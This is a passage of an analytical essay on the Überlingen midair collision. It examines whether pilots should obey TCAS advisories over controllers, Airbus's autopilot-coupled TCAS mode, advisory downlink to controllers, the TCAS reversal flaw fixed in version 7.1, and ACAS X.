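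A better argument for human judgement is that people sometimes know things that TCAS does not take into account. The most common example is an aircraft about to level off. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), most advisories occur within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft reaches its cleared level. TCAS projects the current climb or descent forward and gets no input from the autopilot about where it will stop. If one aircraft is climbing to FL 350 and another is descending to FL 360, both crews may be flying exactly as the controller intends and still receive advisories.

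The crew in such a case knows its own clearance but cannot be sure that the other aircraft will level off. EUROCONTROL therefore says that people can judge whether an advisory was unnecessary only by analysing the data after the encounter. Above FL 100, an advisory counts as a nuisance if, without TCAS, the aircraft would never have been within 2 nautical miles horizontally and 750 feet vertically at the same time.

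TCAS can also work from a wrong height. According to *TCAS RA Display to Controllers* (2017), a study by the Belgian air navigation provider Belgocontrol, TCAS can discard brief errors in another aircraft's reported height but cannot detect a constant one. The FAA notes that the same error reaches air traffic control, so a controller does not necessarily have better information. Controllers can ask a crew to switch off faulty height reporting, but this helps only if they discover the fault before an encounter begins.

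The Tupolev's crew may have believed that the controller knew of an aircraft that TCAS could not detect. *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002*, a page from a research group in Bielefeld, suggests that the controller's "2 o'clock" message led them to infer a third aircraft that was missing from their display. According to the page, the BFU's report later confirmed this conjecture. If they did believe this, refusing to climb towards FL 360 was reasonable. But the message came 17 seconds after the advisory, too late to explain the instructor's first decision. The third aircraft also did not exist, and a crew has no quick way to tell whether a controller has information that TCAS lacks or is mistaken.

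Another objection to giving TCAS the final decision is that it has no backup and an aircraft can legally fly without it. Each aircraft at Überlingen carried one TCAS computer, and a unit fails if it loses the input from its transponder or an altimeter. European rules let an airline fly with TCAS out of service for up to 10 days, although Germany allows only 3, according to EUROCONTROL. But a unit that has stopped working issues no advisories, so it cannot conflict with the controller's instructions. Only a false advisory could cause such a conflict, and the BFU found no sign of a malfunction in either unit.

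The argument from habit is that pilots get used to obeying controllers on the many flights when no advisory occurs. Controllers can keep traffic apart only if crews follow instructions, and a pilot who had learned to second-guess them would be dangerous. Under the rule of priority, pilots need to set this habit aside only when an advisory sounds, but a habit is hard to suspend at a moment's notice. EUROCONTROL warns that a pilot who receives conflicting orders may assume that the controller is fully aware of the situation and has the better solution.

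This is a good reason to expect mistakes and train against them, but not to give the controller's order priority. Crews also need a quick way to refuse that order. The BFU noted that ICAO's standard radio phrases did not cover the Tupolev crew's situation, but pilots can now reply "Unable, TCAS RA".

The Tupolev's crew had learned from their manual to treat the controller as the main defence against collision. That is a reason to judge them leniently, but it does not justify keeping such manuals.

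### Declining an advisory and flying against it

Defenders of the pilot's discretion often merge two permissions: to decline an advisory and to manoeuvre against it. The difference is easiest to see with two aircraft on a collision course at the same level, one told to climb and the other to descend. At cruising height, a crew that responds as the designers intended moves about 700 feet by the closest point. If a crew flying the wrong way moves just as far, the vertical gaps are roughly as follows:

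| Crew told to climb | Other crew descends, as advised | Other crew stays level | Other crew climbs, against its advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs | 1,400 feet | 700 feet | 0 |
| Stays level | 700 feet | 0 | 700 feet |
| Descends | 0 | 700 feet | 1,400 feet |

If the other crew obeys its advisory, staying level instead of climbing halves the vertical gap, and descending removes it. The BFU wrote that once the Tupolev's crew had begun to descend against their advisory, the outcome was "left to chance". The middle column shows that the controller's plan could also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, as he expected.

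Refusing an advisory to descend is safer than following it only if the other crew maneuvers. If both crews refuse, they remain on a collision course. A rule can therefore allow an occasional refusal by one crew, but it cannot allow both crews to treat the advisory as optional.

The table also partly supports Fischer's and Russia's criticism of the Boeing's crew. If their captain had stayed level from the start, the gap would have been about 700 feet whether the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller or TCAS. But he would have had only a few seconds to give up the larger gap that TCAS was arranging, because of an order to the Tupolev that he had probably not taken in. He would also have had to rely on the Tupolev's crew to leave FL 360, when they had not yet acknowledged the controller's order.

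A crew may already be descending when the "climb" advisory sounds, so doing nothing does not always keep the aircraft level. The FAA now explicitly warns against "maneuvers or lack of maneuvers" that produce a vertical speed opposite to the advisory.

The FAA distinguishes between declining an advisory and flying against it. It still lets a crew decline an advisory for the two reasons in its 2001 circular, danger to the aircraft and definite sight of the traffic, but it advises crews not to fly against one solely because a controller has told them to. IFALPA and IFATCA make a sharper distinction. They say that a pilot who decides not to follow an advisory, "for whatever reason", must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

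### What the present rules keep

ICAO has kept wording that gives authority to the pilot. Its current texts, which EUROCONTROL reprints, still make the pilot in command responsible for the action that will best avert a collision, and PANS-OPS describes an advisory as proposing a manoeuvre.

The clause on "best judgement and full authority" also remains, and it is broader than the exception for manoeuvres that would endanger the aircraft. It covers all the procedures that follow it, including the duty to follow an advisory and the ban on flying against it, so read literally, it overrides both. The rest of the chapter fits better with a narrower reading, in which the pilot may refuse a dangerous manoeuvre but may not replace the advisory with a controller's order that he finds more convincing. ICAO could remove the doubt by stating that the clause does not let pilots manoeuvre opposite to an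 advisory merely because a controller has ordered it.

The controller's remaining role is also unsettled. ICAO tells controllers not to try to change an aircraft's flight path after its crew reports an advisory. The FAA lets them continue issuing instructions that do not contradict the advisory. Colombia's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Effectiveness* (2003) called for a more active role, with controllers taking complementary action while crews follow an advisory. This would be useful if the controller moved a third aircraft out of the way, but he would first have to know which way TCAS was sending the other two.

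The case for letting pilots fly against an advisory depends mainly on situations where the other crew is already flying against its own (the last column of the table). The DC-10's pilots near Yaizu faced this and were right to pull up, because they could see the 747 diving in daylight. The Boeing's captain at Überlingen faced it at night and could not see what the other aircraft was doing. How much discretion pilots should have therefore depends on how often other crews disobey, whether a pilot can recognise this in time, and whether TCAS can detect it sooner and reverse the advisory itself.

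## The view that the pilot's choice should be designed out

Crews must obey TCAS over the controller, but they still have to remember this rule and act on it within seconds, perhaps by reversing a manoeuvre they have already begun. Engineers have tried to spare them that choice in two ways. An autopilot can fly the TCAS advisory, so the crew need not decide whether to obey it. The controller's radar screen can also display the advisory, which makes a contrary order less likely.

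### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

To fly an advisory by hand, a pilot must switch off the autopilot and the flight director, which are bars on the main display that show where to steer, and follow the vertical speed indicator instead. FlightGlobal described this as delicate work with a relatively unfamiliar instrument and said that pilots often overreact. Paule Botargues, an Airbus engineer, wrote in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, HindSight (2008), that surprise and stress were the root cause of responses that were late, excessive or in the opposite direction to the advisory, and that the unfamiliar technique added to the stress.

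Airbus's remedy is a function called AP/FD TCAS, after the autopilot and flight director. It puts the advisory into the equipment that crews use for the rest of the flight. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes the steps:

| Event | What the function does | What the pilot flying does |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory | Arms the TCAS mode and displays this to the crew | Announces "TCAS blue" and makes sure that automatic thrust is on |
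| Resolution advisory, autopilot on | Flies to a vertical speed 200 feet a minute inside the green band | Leaves the autopilot on and checks that the vertical speed reaches the green |
| Resolution advisory, autopilot off | Shows the flight director bars, even if the crew had switched them off | Steers by the bars |
| "Clear of conflict" | Returns towards the selected altitude at 1,000 feet a minute | Adjusts the path to the controller's instructions |

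During the manoeuvre, the autopilot can change the load on the aircraft by up to 0.3 g, about three times what the Boeing's captain used at Überlingen, but it does not change the heading. If the advisory only rules out certain vertical speeds and the aircraft is not flying at any of them, the autopilot holds the current vertical speed and keeps the TCAS mode armed in case the danger grows. The crew can return to the manual procedure at any time.

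The function removes the choice only for a crew that still has the autopilot on, so it would not have made the Tupolev climb by itself. The Tupolev's commander pushed the control column forward just as the advisory sounded, which disengaged the autopilot's pitch control. The crew would then have seen steering bars showing a climb while the controller was telling them to descend, and they would still have had to choose. If the commander had started the descent through the autopilot instead, the function would have turned it into a climb, and the instructor could have continued down only by having someone disconnect the autopilot.

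### How far the function has spread

The European regulator certified the function for the A380 in August 2009, according to Airbus' *EASA certifies new "Autopilot/Flight Director" TCAS mode for A380* (2009). Every A350 and A380 now has it, as do A330s built since April 2012 and A320-family aircraft built since February 2017. Older aircraft have been slower to get it. In September 2021, 33% of A330s and 31% of A320-family aircraft had it, according to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, an article in the online aviation safety library SKYbrary. Many of the others already had the necessary equipment, and their operators only had to activate the function.

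Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of resolution advisories. This is good evidence that pilots trust the function, but it does not measure how much sooner or more accurately the aircraft responded. The argument that the function improves responses rests on its design and on how badly crews often do by hand. (Airbus cites a EUROCONTROL study in which only 58.7% of responses were correct.)

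Airbus has also tried to prevent advisories triggered when an aircraft is about to level off near another one. Its TCAS Alert Prevention function responds to the earlier traffic advisory by starting the level-off sooner and reducing the vertical speed. It could prevent many unnecessary advisories, since 65% of those in the EUROCONTROL study were instructions to level off. It would not have helped at Überlingen, because both aircraft were already cruising level.

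Neither Europe nor the United States requires airlines to connect TCAS to the autopilot. The equipment rule that the European Union (2025) amended in February sets no condition about the autopilot. The FAA allows four versions of the equipment in US airspace. Only Airbus's function makes the connection, according to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, so a requirement would exclude other manufacturers' aircraft in their current form. Europe encourages the connection, however. Its programme for modernising air traffic management includes the ATM Master Plan's *Coupling TCAS II RAs to the aircraft auto flight systems*, which aims to make responses more accurate.

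### Showing the advisory to the controller

The other proposal, called RA downlink, sends the advisory to the ground automatically. Danish investigators suggested considering it in 2001, before the Überlingen accident, after an incident in Copenhagen. *ACAS Improvements* (2003), from the pilots' federation IFALPA, asked ICAO for measures to let controllers recognise an aircraft's current advisory status. The BFU's recommendation followed in 2004.

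The main technology already existed. Mode S transponders, a modern type, can report an advisory to ground radar in a format that ICAO had standardised. EUROCONTROL's *FARADS (Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study)* (2007) concluded that the cost to the radar stations should be negligible, but that air traffic centres would have to modify their computer systems.

An automatic downlink could inform controllers of advisories much sooner. For EUROCONTROL's *Study of Latency of RA Downlink* (2007), the consultancy QinetiQ modelled the total delay between an advisory in the cockpit and the controller's understanding of it, including the time the radar antenna takes to rotate. A controller who depends on the radio learns of an advisory after 30 seconds on average. With Mode S, he would know within 9 seconds in 95% of cases. The Boeing's crew reported theirs after 23 seconds. Many crews never report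 at all. SKYbrary's *RA Downlink* (2025) cites 2009 research in which pilots reported only 48% of "climb" and "descend" advisories.

At Überlingen, even a fast downlink would have come too late to stop the controller's first order, which ended as the advisories began. He repeated it seven seconds later. Zurich's radar refreshed every 12 seconds, including at about 21:35:00 and 21:35:12. An advisory that appeared at the first of these refreshes would have given him three seconds' warning before he repeated the order. If it had missed that refresh, he would have seen it only as he was about to give his last message, some 20 seconds before the collision. He had not yet turned to the other workstation then, so the downlink would still have been better than the Boeing's radio call, which he missed.

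### What the trials found

EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009) describes the agency's first experiment, held in November 2003. Thirty controllers from ten European centres watched recorded scenarios with advisories shown on the screen. Most saw clear benefits and expected to give fewer contradictory instructions. They could not control the traffic, so the experiment recorded their opinions but not their performance.

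An interactive experiment followed from October to December 2005, with 12 controllers from four centres. EUROCONTROL (2007) varied whether controllers had the downlink, whether they worked as the executive or the planning controller, and whether the pilot reported promptly or late. In 48 runs, controllers gave only two instructions that contradicted an advisory, both without the downlink. This is very weak evidence that the downlink prevents such instructions, because if half the runs lacked it, both would fall in that half by chance one time in four.

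The controllers understood the encounters better with the downlink, but EUROCONTROL warned that it might have drawn their attention away from other aircraft in the sector. The two later accounts, by Belgocontrol and SKYbrary, report that the simulations showed no such effect. With 12 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

A smaller trial tested four controllers who handle traffic near airports. EUROCONTROL acknowledged that an uneven spread of advisory types between the conditions biased the results against the downlink.

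SESAR, the European air traffic research programme, later ran simulations at Langen in Germany. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports that the idea was feasible, but that the trials did not establish the best procedure, the safety benefit or the right display. The basic difficulty is that advisories are rare, occurring about once in every 1,000 flight hours on short and medium routes, according to Belgocontrol. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* adds that controllers in a simulator tend to separate the aircraft before an advisory can occur, so researchers had to include an unrealistic number of encounters.

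The case for the downlink therefore depends more on the delay figures than on any demonstrated reduction in errors.

### Where controllers see advisories, and why others object

Air navigation providers differ on whether to show advisories to their controllers. The fullest list is Belgocontrol's from 2017. Hungary, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg were using this downlink, while France and the United States had decided against it and Britain's CAA prohibited it. Tokyo, Belfast and Cardiff had installed it and then disabled it, partly because it added another alert to crowded screens. Belgocontrol recommended keeping its own display for information only and turning off its sound.

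Even the users disagreed about how controllers should use the information. In the Czech Republic, the advisory appeared in red above the aircraft's call sign within two seconds, and controllers learned not to contradict it, although they remained responsible for separation until the pilot reported. Hungarian rules told controllers to disregard the display when issuing a clearance, so a controller who followed them literally could order a descent while the screen showed "climb". In practice, Hungarian controllers usually waited for the pilot to confirm the advisory.

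The controllers' federation, IFATCA, opposes the downlink unless strict conditions are met. Auld (2015), one of the federation's technical officers, explained the policy in *Why TCAS Downlinking Is a Bad Idea*. When a crew reports an advisory by radio, the controller learns that the advisory exists, that the crew is following it and that the aircraft is leaving its clearance. Auld argued that an automatic message confirms none of this, because the message may be false and the crew may not be following the advisory.

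False messages seem easier to eliminate than delay. EUROCONTROL specialists told Belgocontrol that up to 95% of the messages reaching the ground were empty ones from faulty equipment, but that computers could easily recognise and remove them. The specialists had never found an error in the type of advisory shown. In response to similar assurances, Auld said that a filter could also remove a real advisory. Because of the delay, the screen may briefly show the old direction after TCAS reverses an advisory, and a controller who relies on it could make matters worse.

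The dispute over responsibility is more fundamental. In 2015 lawyers from EUROCONTROL and the German air navigation provider, DFS, suggested that a controller's responsibility for an aircraft should end once he was "informed" of its advisory, even if he had only seen it on his screen and the pilot had not yet reported it. Belgocontrol rejected this because a displayed advisory does not prove that the crew is obeying it.

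Überlingen supports Belgocontrol's objection. The controller's screen would have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending, and the lawyers' rule would have required him to leave its path alone. The crew needed him to tell them to follow TCAS. Auld asked whether a controller who sees a crew disobey an advisory should speak up, and ICAO had no procedure that answered this. The Czech approach is the most sensible of those in use, since it keeps the controller responsible but teaches him not to contradict the advisory on the screen.

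Auld also objected that TCAS was meant to be independent of everything on the ground. This objection is less persuasive, because displaying the advisory does not affect how TCAS chooses it. He preferred Airbus's autopilot function, which he thought would make responses faster and more accurate without involving another person.

### Who has the authority

Human factors researchers have described the same problem as one of shared authority. Guy Boy (2020) writes in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years* that TCAS moved authority "from the ground to the aircraft, and from humans to machines". He directed PAUSA, a French project in which nine organisations studied how to divide authority in aviation and analysed the Überlingen collision at length. Boy also cites Johannes Weyer, a German sociologist of technology, who in 2006 described TCAS as part of a gradual shift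 from central control to decentralised self-organisation. In Weyer's terms, the controller is the centre, and two aircraft organise themselves when they agree on their manoeuvres by data link.

This explains why a simple ranking was so hard to apply in 2002. The Tupolev's instructor acted as though the controller was still in charge of the encounter, while the Boeing's captain followed the advisory that the two TCAS units had coordinated. Authority had shifted in the equipment before the manuals reflected it. Boy blames a wider habit of designing air and ground technology separately and joining them late, which fits the BFU's finding that the aviation system had not properly integrated TCAS.

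Boy's account is less accurate about the machine's authority. In 2002, TCAS could not move the controls, and the instructor overruled it with one sentence. Boy also attributes the collision to "wrong TCAS usage", which omits the controller's late order and the staffing in Zurich.

PAUSA compared the change in aviation to a shift from an army, where soldiers take orders from above, to an orchestra, where musicians each know their own part but need a common score. The project looked at how tasks and information pass between people and machines, and at whether they share a "common frame of reference". The crews and the controller at Überlingen did not. The downlink would supply part of that shared frame. An autopilot that flies the advisory would not, but it would make the lack of one matter less.

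### Wrong advisories and mixed fleets

The obvious objection to automation is that it removes a check on a wrong advisory. An autopilot would follow an advisory based on a false altitude, but a pilot flying by hand usually cannot detect the error either, so little protection is lost. The objection is stronger when pilots can see the danger. Near Yaizu, the DC-10's pilots pulled up against their advisory with about six seconds left. With Airbus's function, they would first have had to disconnect the autopilot. That takes little time, but people who are monitoring a machine may be slower to intervene than people already at the controls.

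On the other hand, a pilot who does not have to fly the manoeuvre can attend to other things. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls and did not report his advisory while the frequency was still free. If an autopilot had flown the manoeuvre, he might have reported it before the controller repeated his order.

Mixed fleets create a different risk, because the right habit in one aircraft is wrong in another. A pilot with Airbus's function should normally leave the autopilot on, but a pilot without it must switch the autopilot off. Airbus says this is "not an issue", because crews can check the aircraft's configuration before the flight and the armed TCAS mode appears at the traffic advisory. If it does not appear, the pilot announces "TCAS, I have control" and prepares to fly by hand. The crew therefore get a reminder some seconds before they have to act. They still need to practise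 both procedures, and the training programmes that Airbus cites recommend TCAS practice only once every three years.

Two aircraft can also meet when only one has the function. This is not a problem if both crews comply, because the autopilot flies the manoeuvre that TCAS expects of a pilot. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that TCAS allows for a five-second delay before a pilot responds, so a quicker autopilot should only increase the separation. But if the other crew flies against its advisory, the autopilot will keep following its own, taking both aircraft in the same vertical direction. If the Boeing alone had carried the function at Überlingen, its autopilot would have descended as TCAS commanded, just as its captain did, and only a new advisory or a pilot disconnecting the autopilot would have changed the aircraft's path.

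## Would other responses or other software have prevented the collision?

Several other responses would have kept the two aircraft apart, and a few would have worked even in the last half-minute. The recorded heights and speeds allow rough estimates of how far apart the aircraft would have been in each case. They also help explain why TCAS never reversed its advisories, although the software could do so and one crew was doing the opposite of what it advised. European engineers had found this weakness in the software two years before the accident.

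### The gaps that other responses would have left

The Boeing's flight recorder showed an average height of 36,005 feet before the encounter. Twenty-five minutes before the accident, a ground station at Linz, Austria, had measured the Tupolev at 36,040 feet. They collided at 34,890 feet, so each had lost a little over 1,100 feet in the 36 seconds after the advisories.

| Tupolev | Boeing | Estimated vertical gap |
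|---|---|---|
| Climbs at 1,500 feet a minute | Descends at 1,500 feet a minute | 1,400 feet |
| Descends, as recorded | Stays level | 1,100 feet |
| Climbs at 1,500 feet a minute | Stays level | 700 feet |
| Descends, as recorded | Descends, but never faster than 1,500 feet a minute | 400 feet |
| Obeys "increase climb" 8 seconds before the impact | Descends, as recorded | 170 feet |
| Descends, as recorded | Descends, as recorded | 0 |

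If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet beneath it, or 1,000 feet if the commander had levelled off at FL 350 as ordered. The BFU gives no figure but also concludes that the controller's order came too late to preserve separation and would have averted the collision "if TCAS would not have reacted".

The estimate for a climb assumes the standard response, a quarter-g acceleration after a five-second delay, which gains about 740 feet in 36 seconds. The Tupolev would have climbed only about 680 feet because its nose was already dropping when the advisory sounded. The Boeing would have descended about 700 feet if its captain had held the rate that his first advisory required, leaving a vertical gap of about 1,400 feet.

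This fits EUROCONTROL's finding, from simulations using three data sources, that the first advisories would have worked if both crews had followed them. The BFU does not give the gap in those simulations, but the estimate of 1,400 feet leaves plenty of room for slow or imprecise flying.

The Tupolev could almost certainly have made the climb. An aircraft flying at 489 knots would have lost only about 17 knots in gaining 700 feet if its engines still balanced the drag, based on the exchange of speed for height that the Japanese investigators worked out for the 747. The crew had just reduced thrust, so they would have had to restore it or lose somewhat more speed.

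The Boeing's second TCAS advisory made matters worse. By 21:35:10 the Tupolev was about 50 feet below the Boeing and descending faster. If the Boeing's captain had kept descending at 1,500 feet a minute, the Tupolev would have moved farther below him. Instead, he followed the advisory to increase his descent and caught up with the Tupolev. The BFU confirms that the height difference shrank when he complied. He could not have known this, and he did what his training required.

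Following even the Tupolev's last advisory might have been enough to prevent the collision. Later advisories call for a faster and firmer response than the first, with a delay of 2.5 seconds and an acceleration of 0.35 g, according to *SIR Final Report* (Chabert 2004), a study for EUROCONTROL by the French consultancy Sofréavia. The last advisory came eight seconds before the collision, so the crew would have had five and a half seconds to pull up, enough to lift the Tupolev about 170 feet above its actual path. A startled crew would probably have managed less.

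The missing visual conflict alert could have made all these manoeuvres unnecessary. The aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other at about 21:34:59, so the alert would have appeared two minutes earlier, at about 21:32:59. The controller could have preserved separation with a normal descent until 21:33:49, which would have given him about 50 seconds to notice the alert and instruct a crew to descend. The BFU believes that the alert would have drawn his attention in time to resolve the conflict without TCAS becoming involved.

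The control centre at Karlsruhe received a conflict alert at 21:33:24, and its controllers tried eleven times to telephone Zurich, but technicians had switched off the direct lines there. Zurich's computer issued an audible alert at 21:35:00, but nobody in the control room heard it.

### How TCAS chose the directions

TCAS first works out how soon the aircraft will be closest:

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

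At 21:34:42 the aircraft were 9.94 nautical miles apart and closing at about 718 knots. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 50 seconds, close to the 48-second threshold for a traffic advisory. At 21:34:56 they were 7.11 nautical miles apart, which gives 36 seconds, close to the 35-second threshold for a resolution advisory. TCAS issues an advisory only if the aircraft are also projected to pass close together, which it checks by extending both flight paths in a straight line. Both aircraft were flying level, so the projected vertical gap was only about 50 feet.

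TCAS then calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, each starting after a five-second delay. Katz and colleagues explain that it selects the direction that leaves the larger gap. The Tupolev was about 50 feet higher, so climbing 700 feet would have put it about 750 feet from a level Boeing, while descending 700 feet would have put it only about 650 feet away. TCAS then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that achieves the required gap.

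TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb because of a tiny difference in height. Both aircraft reported their heights in steps of 25 feet, and the BFU found that they were one or two steps apart. If the Boeing had been slightly higher than the Tupolev, TCAS would have instructed the Tupolev's crew to descend, as the controller did.

If the controller had ordered the Tupolev to descend ten seconds earlier, it would already have been descending and lower than the Boeing when TCAS issued its advisories at 21:34:56, and TCAS would probably have told it to descend. The order would still have come too late to preserve separation, but it would have matched the advisory.

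The two units must also coordinate their instructions. Every aircraft with a modern Mode S transponder has a unique address, and the unit with the lower address is the leader. It chooses a direction first and sends the other unit a message, "do not climb" or "do not descend", which rules out one direction. The Tupolev's address was 154F38 in hexadecimal and the Boeing's was 894012, so the Tupolev's unit was the leader.

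The TCAS units coordinate only the direction of their advisories, and each determines independently when to call for a faster climb or descent. The BFU explains that the software bases this timing on an extrapolated path rather than on tracked values, so two units in the same encounter can issue the call at different times. The Boeing's crew received "increase descent" 14 seconds after the first advisory. The Tupolev's crew, who were disobeying their advisory, received "increase climb" 14 seconds later.

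### Why the advisories did not reverse

Both aircraft had version 7.0 of the TCAS software. The previous version could not reverse advisories when both aircraft had TCAS. The designers added this ability to version 7.0 for encounters in which the first choice of direction had clearly become wrong, particularly because one pilot was not following the advisory, as happened at Überlingen.

A reversal would have told the Tupolev's crew to descend, as they were already doing, and the Boeing's crew to climb. The BFU lists four conditions for it:

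| Condition | At Überlingen |
|---|---|
| At least 9 seconds have passed since the first advisory | Met from 21:35:05 |
| At least 4 seconds remain before the calculated collision | Met until 21:35:28 |
| The new directions give a larger projected gap than the old ones, and more than 100 feet | Probably not met |
| The aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction | Not met |

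The timing conditions left 23 seconds in which TCAS could have reversed the advisories, but the last condition also required the Tupolev to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing. The Tupolev started slightly above the Boeing, and the vertical speeds in its TCAS memory suggest that it was never more than about 70 to 85 feet below. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, describes this as a flaw in version 7.0 and says it contributed to the events at Überlingen and near Yaizu.

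By obeying, the Boeing captain helped keep the aircraft within those 100 feet. If he had continued at 1,500 feet a minute, the Tupolev would probably have been more than 100 feet below him within about five seconds, which would have removed one obstacle to a reversal.

The condition on the projected gap raised a different problem, because Version 7.0 assumed that the crew of its own aircraft would follow the advisory. The Tupolev's unit therefore kept comparing the climb it had advised with the descent its crew were actually making, and the climb would have given the larger projected gap.

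The designers made reversals difficult because pilots would lose confidence in a device that kept changing its instructions, and because a reversal can itself cause harm. Chabert describes encounters in which a crew has climbed through its cleared level and is starting to return to it when TCAS issues an advisory to keep climbing. TCAS detects the descent and reverses the advisory just as the crew begin to obey the first one. Both crews may comply correctly and the aircraft still end up closer together.

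### The correction proposed in 2000

A EUROCONTROL monitoring project identified the problem in early 2000 and that year developed a correction called change proposal 112 (CP112). CP112 made it easier for TCAS to reverse an advisory when it detected an aircraft moving opposite to its advisory, and harder when a reversal was likely to send the aircraft through each other's levels twice.

The project then found real cases. Besides Yaizu and Überlingen, Chabert lists one in Belgium, one in Germany and two in France between July 2001 and March 2002. In the Belgian case, a crew climbed past their cleared level towards another aircraft and then descended against a "climb" advisory. Radar showed a vertical gap of 108 feet at the closest point. When Chabert's team simulated the encounter, version 7.0 reversed the advisories, but only one second before the aircraft were closest. From such cases the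 project estimated that an aircraft in European airspace would meet this problem about once in every 210,000 flight hours.

A serious limitation of CP112 was that only the leader could start a reversal, so the correction worked in about half the cases, depending on which aircraft had the lower address. At Überlingen the disobeying aircraft was the leader, which was the favourable arrangement. If the addresses had been swapped, the aircraft might have collided even with CP112.

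EUROCONTROL simulated the accident with CP112 installed. According to the BFU, TCAS would have reversed the first advisories, and the aircraft would have had sufficient vertical separation if the Boeing's crew had obeyed the reversal. Chabert writes only that the change "could have provided safety benefit" by making a reversal possible.

How much a reversal would have helped depends on when it came, which neither account gives. If the Boeing's crew had received an instruction to climb at 21:35:10, instead of one to increase their descent, a response of the expected speed and firmness would have left a gap of about 1,300 feet. The same response to a reversal ten seconds later would have left more than 400 feet. But the Boeing's captain had begun his descent with a change of only about 0.1 g. If he had pulled up equally gently after the later reversal, the gap would have been about 150 feet.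 These figures assume that the Tupolev's crew kept descending, which is likely, since TCAS would then have given them the same instruction as the controller.

### What the improved version could and could not do

Chabert's team produced an improved version, CP112E, in 2004. It no longer assumes that the crew of its own aircraft are following its instructions. It monitors the vertical gap projected for the point where the two aircraft will be closest, and can start a reversal from either aircraft if they are heading for a collision. The change also covers encounters with aircraft that have no working TCAS, and it dealt with a side effect of CP112 that had made the outcome worse in one type of encounter in an American test set.

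Chabert measured the benefit with a "risk ratio", the probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The team used two large sets of artificial encounters. ICAO's standard set tests the software severely but represents no real airspace, while the other set is more realistic and based on French and British radar data.

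| Encounter | ICAO set: 7.0 | ICAO set: with CP112E | European set: 7.0 | European set: with CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews comply | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Both have TCAS, one crew does not comply | 11.0% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 9.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 12.5% |

When one crew failed to comply, the risk was eight to ten times higher, and the CP112E software change removed only part of that increase. In the realistic set of encounters, CP112E cut the risk in such cases by 12%, whereas getting both crews to comply would have cut it by almost 90%. Better software therefore reduces the risk much less than compliance does, though it requires no extra effort from the crews.

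The figures also support the warning in ICAO's 1997 training guidance that a crew who ignore an advisory can leave the other aircraft worse off than if they had no TCAS. This was true in both sets with version 7.0, but only in the European set with CP112E.

The simulated crews who did not comply stayed on their original paths, only some of which ran against the advisory. When a crew actively descends against "climb", the averages may therefore understate both the danger and the benefit of CP112E. Simulations of actual encounters are better evidence for that situation. Chabert's team tested CP112E on four such encounters, including Überlingen, and reports that it improved the reversal logic's behaviour in them.

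### Thirteen years to a full requirement

CP112E became part of TCAS version 7.1. The article *TCAS II version 7.1*, which has the same title as EUROCONTROL's briefing, gives the European requirement as Regulation 1332/2011 of 16 December 2011. New aircraft had to have version 7.1 from 1 March 2012 and existing ones from 1 December 2015. ICAO set later dates of 1 January 2014 for new installations and 1 January 2017 for all units. Europe thus completed the change more than 13 years after the collision and 15 years after its engineers first proposed a correction.

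The delay was partly due to the design of TCAS, whose software consists of many interlocking rules. Katz and colleagues note that even a small change can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. CP112's side effect was an example. Europe also needed American agreement because they shared the technical standard. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which had long helped the FAA stress-test the software in simulations, describes CP112E as a significant change to the reversal logic.

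Not all manufacturers thought the correction was urgent. In comments EASA published on the proposed European requirement, Boeing called the new reversal logic "an incremental safety benefit" and supported it if airlines thought it necessary and cost-effective. Version 7.1 also replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", which Boeing opposed. Because the two changes were combined, a dispute over one could delay the other.

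CP112 probably could not have been in both aircraft by July 2002. Engineers had found the problem only two years earlier, the first correction worked in half the cases, and airlines were still installing version 7.0. The long delay after the accident is harder to defend. By July 2004 EUROCONTROL had a tested draft and a recommendation to introduce it as soon as possible, and the problem had occurred again over France that February.

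### How ACAS X chooses

The FAA began supporting the development of ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, at the start of the 2010s. ACAS X replaces TCAS's rules with a table that lists, for each possible situation, a numerical penalty for every advisory the system could issue. The system selects the advisory with the lowest penalty. The version for large airliners, ACAS Xa, gives pilots the same vertical advisories as TCAS.

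Five quantities define a situation: the height difference, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The designers assign a very large cost to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A computer then fills in the table backwards, starting from the moment of collision:

C(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min C(s′, a′)

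Here C(s, a) is the total expected cost of advisory *a* in situation *s*, and c(s, a) is its immediate cost. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that situation *s′* follows, and the last term is the cost of the best advisory *a′* available then. The total therefore takes into account everything that might happen next, assuming the system chooses the best available advisory at each later step.

ACAS X handles disobedience better in principle because it assigns probabilities to how pilots and aircraft might behave. TCAS calculates as if both aircraft will continue in straight lines until its own crew respond after five seconds. ACAS X allows for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for a pilot whose delay varies. It also allows for measurement errors by averaging its scores for each possible advisory over the situations the aircraft might be in. Katz and colleagues give Überlingen as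 an example of what can go wrong when pilots don't behave as TCAS assumes.

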